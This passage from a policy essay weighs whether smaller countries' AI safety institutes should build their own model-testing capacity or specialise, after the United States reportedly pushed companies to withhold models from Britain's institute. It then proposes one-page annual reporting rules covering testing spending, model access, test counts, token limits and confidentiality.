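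The opposing worry is that smaller institutes will depend on Britain and the United States for tests of the most dangerous abilities if they specialise in languages or guidance. Both countries have changed policy since 2025. Britain dropped bias and free speech from its institute's work, and the United States restricted its centre's public reports. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

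September's request that companies keep new models from the British institute is stronger evidence still. According to Stan, it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Reuters reports that the head of that office, Sean Cairncross, is one of the two officials invited to co-manage the American centre. An official responsible for one member of the Network therefore ran the office that asked companies to withhold models from another member. The British institute is America's closest partner in testing, so a small institute could hardly expect better treatment.

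Supporters of national ability can also point to a wider trend toward AI sovereignty, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about AI. The report notes that governments justify domestic computing partly as insurance against export controls and disputes. The number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 to 44 between 2018 and 2025.

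The specialisers' best reply is that a full national institute would not have solved the problem. Britain had the largest technical team in this comparison and still didn't get Mythos 5.1. A second hacking team in Ottawa or Seoul wouldn't have got it either, and 44 supercomputers can't run the model without its weights, which are in California. These countries lack bargaining power, and they may get more of it by negotiating together than by each copying the British institute. The specialisers can add that the disruption was short. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access was restored.

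The other side can fairly reply that the 17 days run from the first press report of the request. Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the reversal, and developers released three more major models in between. American policy was also inconsistent. Two days before news of the reversal, the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, although the president had often dismissed binding safety rules, according to The Straits Times. A government that relies on an ally's tests has to plan for the ally changing its policy again.

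National testers are also useful without early access. They can test open models, test closed ones as soon as they are public, and repeat a partner's result to see whether it holds. Perhaps most usefully, they can tell their own ministers which questions a partner's report leaves unanswered, which is difficult for people who have never run such a test.

Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different resources. A partner can't take back software that others have already downloaded. Several national institutes use Britain's Inspect, and they could keep running their copies if Britain stopped maintaining it. Published results are nearly as safe. But a partner can suddenly cut off access to unreleased models and confidential findings, and a bigger domestic team doesn't protect against that.

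This suggests that every country should have a small core of testers, and that institutes should specialise in subjects beyond it. The core would run standard tests on open and newly released models and repeat a sample of partners' results. Four testers would cost about $812,000 a year, at the American centre's expected $203,000 each. Hacking tests on 20 models at the 50-million-token limit would add at most $426,000. The total, about $1.2 million, is less than a fifth of Canada's yearly average. It excludes managers, offices and a secure test environment, and four people couldn't cover biology as well as hacking. They could still check enough that their country wouldn't have to accept every result on trust. At least two institutes in different countries should be able to cover each subject beyond the core, so that no single government can end the work.

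### When the figures become promises

CSIS also suggested that the Network might require prospective members to show a minimum of expertise and capacity. If membership or influence depends on the indicators, governments will have a reason to improve them even if testing doesn't improve. Three of the indicators are especially easy to inflate.

Spending is the easiest measure to inflate, because a government can relabel money it had already planned to spend. In Britain's October package, HM Treasury announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, up to £200 million in model credits for that lab from OpenAI and Anthropic, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. All of this is separate from the institute. British officials have not relabelled it, but a government could call the whole £370 million "AI safety and security testing", which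 is more than six times the institute's planned annual budget, without hiring one more person to test models.

A rule would expose relabelling if it required the institute to report what it spent on testing in the past year, restate the previous year's figure using the same definition, and list any money already included in an earlier announcement. Relabelled spending would then raise both years' figures, so it would not appear as growth.

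Access agreements are also easy to collect. A developer can sign a memorandum that promises "collaboration" without ever giving the institute a model. Even a real agreement can lose its value without anybody ending it. DSIT's annual report listed Britain's agreements as an achievement in July 2026. That statement was still true in late September, but by then Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

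Each institute would publish how many frontier models developers released that year and how many it received, grouped by depth of access and number of days before release. This would expose shallow agreements, because an institute that had signed six memoranda but received no models would have to report zero models received.

The third trick is to count easy tests many times. An institute can run a benchmark that every good model passes, repeat it for each minor version and report dozens of evaluations. It can also raise its count by lowering the token limit on each attempt. At the same price per token, 20 attempts with 2.5 million tokens cost as much as one with 50 million, but the lower limit makes the tests more likely to miss a dangerous ability. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises the British institute's advice to always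 interpret an estimate of cyber risk in light of the compute budget behind it, and its warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Each model version should have one entry listing the risks tested, the number of tasks and attempts, the token limit and the staff time. The entry should also flag any benchmark on which every model in the comparison scored at least 95 per cent. That would include all three mathematics benchmarks in the American report on GLM-5.2.

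These rules fit on one page, along with a few that deal with staff, partners and political limits:

| Line | What the institute reports each year | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | units, contractors and partners included, with any changes since last year | everything except classified units |
| Money | spending on testing, last year's figure on the same definition, sums already announced; grants, one-off costs and help in kind shown separately | everything except classified work |
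| Staff | full-time equivalents who tested models, by risk area; vacancies; departures | ranges for small teams |
| Access | frontier models released; models received, by depth and days before release | totals, after a delay |
| Tests | for each model version: risks, tasks, attempts, token limit, tester-weeks, benchmarks that no longer separate models | full entries for released models, totals for the rest |
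| Results | days from access to first usable result; serious flaws reported; fixes that held on a second test | totals |
| Outside checks | results that another institute repeated, and whether they agreed | everything except weapons tests |
| Limits | tests that officials or developers stopped or forbade; who decides on publication | the number of tests and the name of the office that decides |

In a table comparing institutes, any cell that would otherwise be blank should be marked "zero", "not measured" or "withheld". Readers currently can't usually tell these apart. An institute that received no unreleased models looks the same as one that received ten but isn't allowed to disclose it.

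Someone also has to check the page. National auditors could confirm the money and staff from accounts and payrolls, but they couldn't easily tell whether an institute had a version of a model without safeguards, which the developer could confirm. If each developer published, after releasing a model, when it gave the model to each institute and how much access it allowed, readers could compare that record with the institute's page.

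### What security would keep secret

Some information has to stay confidential, such as the tasks in a weapons test and any weakness that a developer hasn't fixed. The British government refuses to say which models its institute is testing. That is reasonable while tests are under way, but withholding an annual total six months later is much harder to justify.

Totals can still identify companies or people when the numbers are small. If an institute has agreements with only two developers and reports that it received models from one of them, people in the industry will quickly work out which one refused. If it has three biology testers and reports that two left, it has nearly named them. Reporting ranges such as "fewer than five" solves most of this problem for staff. For access, the institute could combine two years' figures, though a sudden loss of access like the one in September 2026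 would then take longer to show up.

Classified testing is harder to report because the National Security Agency is unlikely to publish how many models it tests or how many people do it, and readers would learn very little from a range wide enough to be safe. The American page would have to list several items as "withheld", and members of Congress with the right clearances would have to check the full version. Allies that depend on American results could also ask to see it under their existing intelligence-sharing agreements. Japan and Singapore might get less than Britain, which would leave them relying on test results without knowing the capacity behind them.
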